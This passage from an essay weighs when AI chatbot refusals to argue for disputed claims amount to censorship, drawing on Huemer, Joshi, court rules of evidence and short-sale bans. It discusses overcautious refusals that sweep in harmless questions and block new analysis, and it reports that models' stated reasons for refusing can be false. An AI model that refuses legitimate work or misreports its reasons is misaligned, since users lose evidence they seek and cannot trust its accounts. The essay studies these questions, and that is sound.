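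Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij goes further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that people underestimate their own biases, so they will seldom volunteer for help overcoming them. But he holds that interference is justified only if there is good evidence that it will probably leave the people affected better informed than the alternatives would, and if moral or practical reasons don't count against it.

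Courts show that withholding evidence can sometimes lead to more accurate beliefs, but they have safeguards that chatbots lack. Lawyers for both sides can argue about what the jury should hear, the rules of evidence are public, and a higher court can correct the judge. The exclusion affects only the jurors and ends with the trial. A chatbot's refusal may affect millions of users, who have no lawyer to argue for the missing evidence.

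AI companies would also struggle to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition, because there is experimental evidence that answers can correct false beliefs but no such evidence yet for refusals.

### Declining to help as an editorial choice

Another defence is that when an AI company's system declines to write something, the company is making an editorial choice, not censoring anyone. A newspaper does the same when it rejects an article, and the writer can take her work elsewhere. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American law protects AI companies' choices of training data, objectives and guardrails as it protects newspapers' editorial choices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also treats a developer's decision to withhold an output as editorial.

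Barthold relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms' content moderation. But the Court sent both cases before it back to lower courts without deciding whether the state laws at issue were constitutional, as the legal scholar Eric Goldman (2024) explains.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion suggests a possible limit to this defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* includes an example in which people decide to remove posts that take a certain position on public health, then build an algorithm to find them. Barrett thought the First Amendment would protect this because the algorithm only carries out a human decision. She was less sure about an AI system that determines on its own what to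 remove. Some chatbot refusals seem closer to that case, since nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone chose them.

A company's legal right to restrict a claim also doesn't show that it should. In *When to Suppress Speech*, Huemer (2022) sets the legal question aside and asks when private organisations ought to silence people whose ideas they reject. A company could accept his advice against suppressing sincere opinions and still oppose any law that forced it to follow that advice.

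Joshi's definition of censorship gives some support to the editorial defence. An act is censorship only if it intentionally prevents or significantly discourages someone from communicating a claim. An editor who rejects a paper for poor quality isn't censoring it, but one who rejects an article to please an advertiser probably is. A chatbot that declines to draft a post usually doesn't prevent the user from writing it herself.

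He also thinks censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local. A book club for mystery novels can ban talk of quantum physics without slowing physics research. A small company's customer service chatbot could refuse to discuss the origin of COVID-19 for similar reasons. The effects would be much less local if the chatbot were one that more than half of American users rely on as their main assistant.

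Joshi's conditions therefore apply more strongly to some AI refusals than to others. They apply weakly when one of several chatbots refuses to polish a post, because the evidence is still available and the user can go elsewhere. They apply more strongly when all the major chatbots refuse, or when a refusal stops someone from finding or analysing new evidence. They apply almost fully when an AI system deletes other people's posts.

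### Weighing the costs of a mistake

Huemer thinks Mill asked for too much certainty. Mill's argument would work only if suppressing a true idea did infinite harm, so Huemer compares the expected harm of suppressing an idea with the expected harm of allowing it.

Suppose a claim is 10% likely to be true. If it is false, letting it spread costs 1 unit, which might stand for a certain number of people refusing a useful treatment. If it is true, suppressing it costs 12 units. There is a 90% chance that the restriction prevents the smaller cost and a 10% chance that it causes the larger one:

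expected saving = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

expected cost = 0.1 × 12 = 1.2

The restriction does more harm than good, even though the claim is probably false. The harm and good would be equal if suppressing a true claim did 9 units of harm.

The result is sensitive to the 10% estimate. If the claim were only 5% likely to be true, the restriction would prevent 0.95 units of loss and cause 0.6, so it would be worthwhile. A censor who is slightly too confident that the claim is false can therefore make the wrong decision even if she estimates both losses correctly.

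Huemer gives several reasons to expect such overconfidence. If informed people disagree about a question, many of them must be wrong, and people are particularly biased when they judge political evidence. He also argues that people who suppress speech have nearly always been on the wrong side, citing the Catholic Church's campaign against the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun and the Nazi and communist governments. This last argument is weak because it relies on famous cases.

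The company could also leave the claim up and rebut it. Suppose a rebuttal removes 80% of the harm from a false claim. Suppose also that rebutting a true claim does a fifth as much harm as suppressing it, because people can still read the claim and judge it for themselves. The table gives the total expected harm of each policy.

| Policy | If suppressing a true claim costs 12 | If suppressing a true claim costs 5 |
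|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim unanswered | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Restrict it | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Leave it up and rebut it | 0.42 | 0.28 |

In the right-hand column, restriction looks reasonable when rebuttal isn't an option. Once rebuttal is available, restriction is the best policy only if the loss from suppressing a true claim is less than 2.25 units.

Rebuttal has this advantage only if it hurts false claims much more than true ones. If it removed 20% of the harm from a false claim and did a fifth of the damage to a true one, the break-even point would go back up to 9 units. Rebuttals may also come too late in an emergency, since a false rumour that a vaccine is poisonous, for example, could do most of its damage in a day.

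These figures assume that a restriction blocks the claim completely, but a chatbot's refusals might block only one in six attempts to argue for it. If the harm prevented and the harm caused both shrink to a sixth, the restriction prevents 0.15 units and causes 0.2, so it still isn't worthwhile. But the harm caused may not shrink in proportion. If many people can make the same argument, a true claim will probably reach the public anyway, and the refusals might cause only 0.05 units of harm. If the refusals stop the only person who has found decisive evidence, they could cause the full 1.2.

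A company can therefore more easily justify refusing to write another copy of a familiar argument than refusing to help with a new analysis.

### Milder designs

A company that decides to restrict a claim can limit the damage in several ways, most of which regulators have tried with short sales.

| Design | In a share market | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The ban has an end date | The restriction lapses after 90 days unless the company renews it |
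| Published rules | The regulator lists the shares covered | The company lists the claims its system won't argue for |
| Reason for a refusal | The regulator explains why it imposed the ban | Each refusal cites the law or company policy behind it |
| Narrow scope | The ban covers only naked short sales | The restriction covers one discredited argument |
| Evidence on both sides | Trading continues while the company answers its critics | The answer makes both cases and indicates which is stronger |

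Time limits address Joshi's point that a censor's justification weakens, and they also limit the harm from a mistaken restriction. Suppose a false claim still does 1 unit of harm, but suppressing a true one does 1 unit for every month the restriction lasts. If the claim has a 10% chance of being true, restricting it would be worthwhile only if the restriction lasted less than nine months.

The main risk is that renewal becomes routine. South Korea's most recent short-sale ban was supposed to end in June 2024 but lasted until March 2025. A company could require fresh evidence for each renewal, but the employees who imposed the restriction might also judge that evidence. People may also misread the end of a restriction as a sign that the claim is true. A fixed end date helps, because people can't infer anything about the evidence from a restriction that expires on schedule. With an open-weight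 model, however, the company can't remove the restriction from copies that people have already downloaded.

Published rules let readers allow for missing arguments, as traders allow for missing short sales in Diamond and Verrecchia's model. They can also reduce what Huemer calls penumbral suppression, where people avoid a whole subject because they don't know exactly what is forbidden. Huemer thinks many academics avoid race and sex for this reason. An AI with a vague rule about the origin of COVID-19 might refuse harmless questions about laboratory safety.

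But a company can't publish restrictions it doesn't know about, and some refusals may be accidental results of training. An incomplete list could be worse than none, because readers might assume that critics were free to object to every unlisted claim and take too much reassurance from their silence. To reduce this risk, the company could regularly ask its models for both sides of many disputes and publish how often they refuse each side.

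Giving the reason for a refusal may help users trust an AI system. An article in the National Law Review argues that unexplained bans on juror research make people distrust the courts. In 2010, for example, a body of senior American judges suggested instructions that told jurors not to research a case on websites but did not explain why they shouldn't look up something like the meaning of a medical term. Explaining a refusal lets people scrutinize the restriction rather than the critic, whom short-seller disclosure rules expose.

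But a model's stated reason can be false, as the Oversight Board found. A government could require companies to give accurate reasons, but it would then have to decide which outputs needed an explanation. The Cato Institute asks how the FTC, under its draft policy on ideological distortion, would tell a deliberate distortion from a mistake, or from a one-sided answer that the evidence supports.

Cato gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. After the Trump administration blocked the model over security concerns, Anthropic rereleased it with filters that send questions on certain subjects to less capable models. Cato thinks the FTC's proposal would treat this as deceptive. Anthropic could probably avoid that by telling users about the filters, but that wouldn't resolve Cato's broader worry about who judges which answers are "ideological".

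Narrow restrictions leave more room for criticism, although in the 2008 and 2009 data even bans on naked short sales made trading more expensive. Narrow restrictions can also fail when the evidence is spread among many people. A company might block any argument for a claim that doesn't make the claim more likely than not. Suppose the claim starts at 10%, and five researchers each have an independent finding that doubles the odds in its favour. Each finding alone would raise the probability to only 18%, so the company would block all five, even though together they would raise it to 78%. Joshi describes a similar problem for censors who want to suppress criticism of a useful belief until it shows that the belief is badly wrong.

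A company could instead restrict what users do with an argument. Huemer would allow private companies to suppress lies about matters of fact but not sincere opinions. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a user is sincere, but it can refuse to write 500 posts under invented names, whichever side they support. Joshi doesn't count the removal of spam bots as censorship. The closest financial counterpart is a law against market manipulation, which applies whether someone pushes a price up or down. But restricting mass posting would do nothing about a single persuasive falsehood.

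The last design is to answer with the evidence on both sides. An expert can warn people about a misleading argument before they hear it and explain why it fails. Joshi prefers this to censorship because it doesn't block good evidence. Joshi also argues that people lose their justification for believing experts unless the experts are seen to answer even poor objections, an argument Levy responds to in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. Answering poor objections could be a lot of work for human experts, since people keep raising them, but a chatbot can answer the same one repeatedly without taking scientists away from their research.

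To avoid false balance, such answers should also indicate which view the evidence supports. The company might misjudge the evidence, but the user could still see the arguments and check them. A harder problem is that a user can delete the rebuttal and publish only the false half of the answer. Her readers would then get none of the benefit that rebuttal provides in the decision example. To reach them, a correction would have to appear beside the post, as Community Notes do on X.
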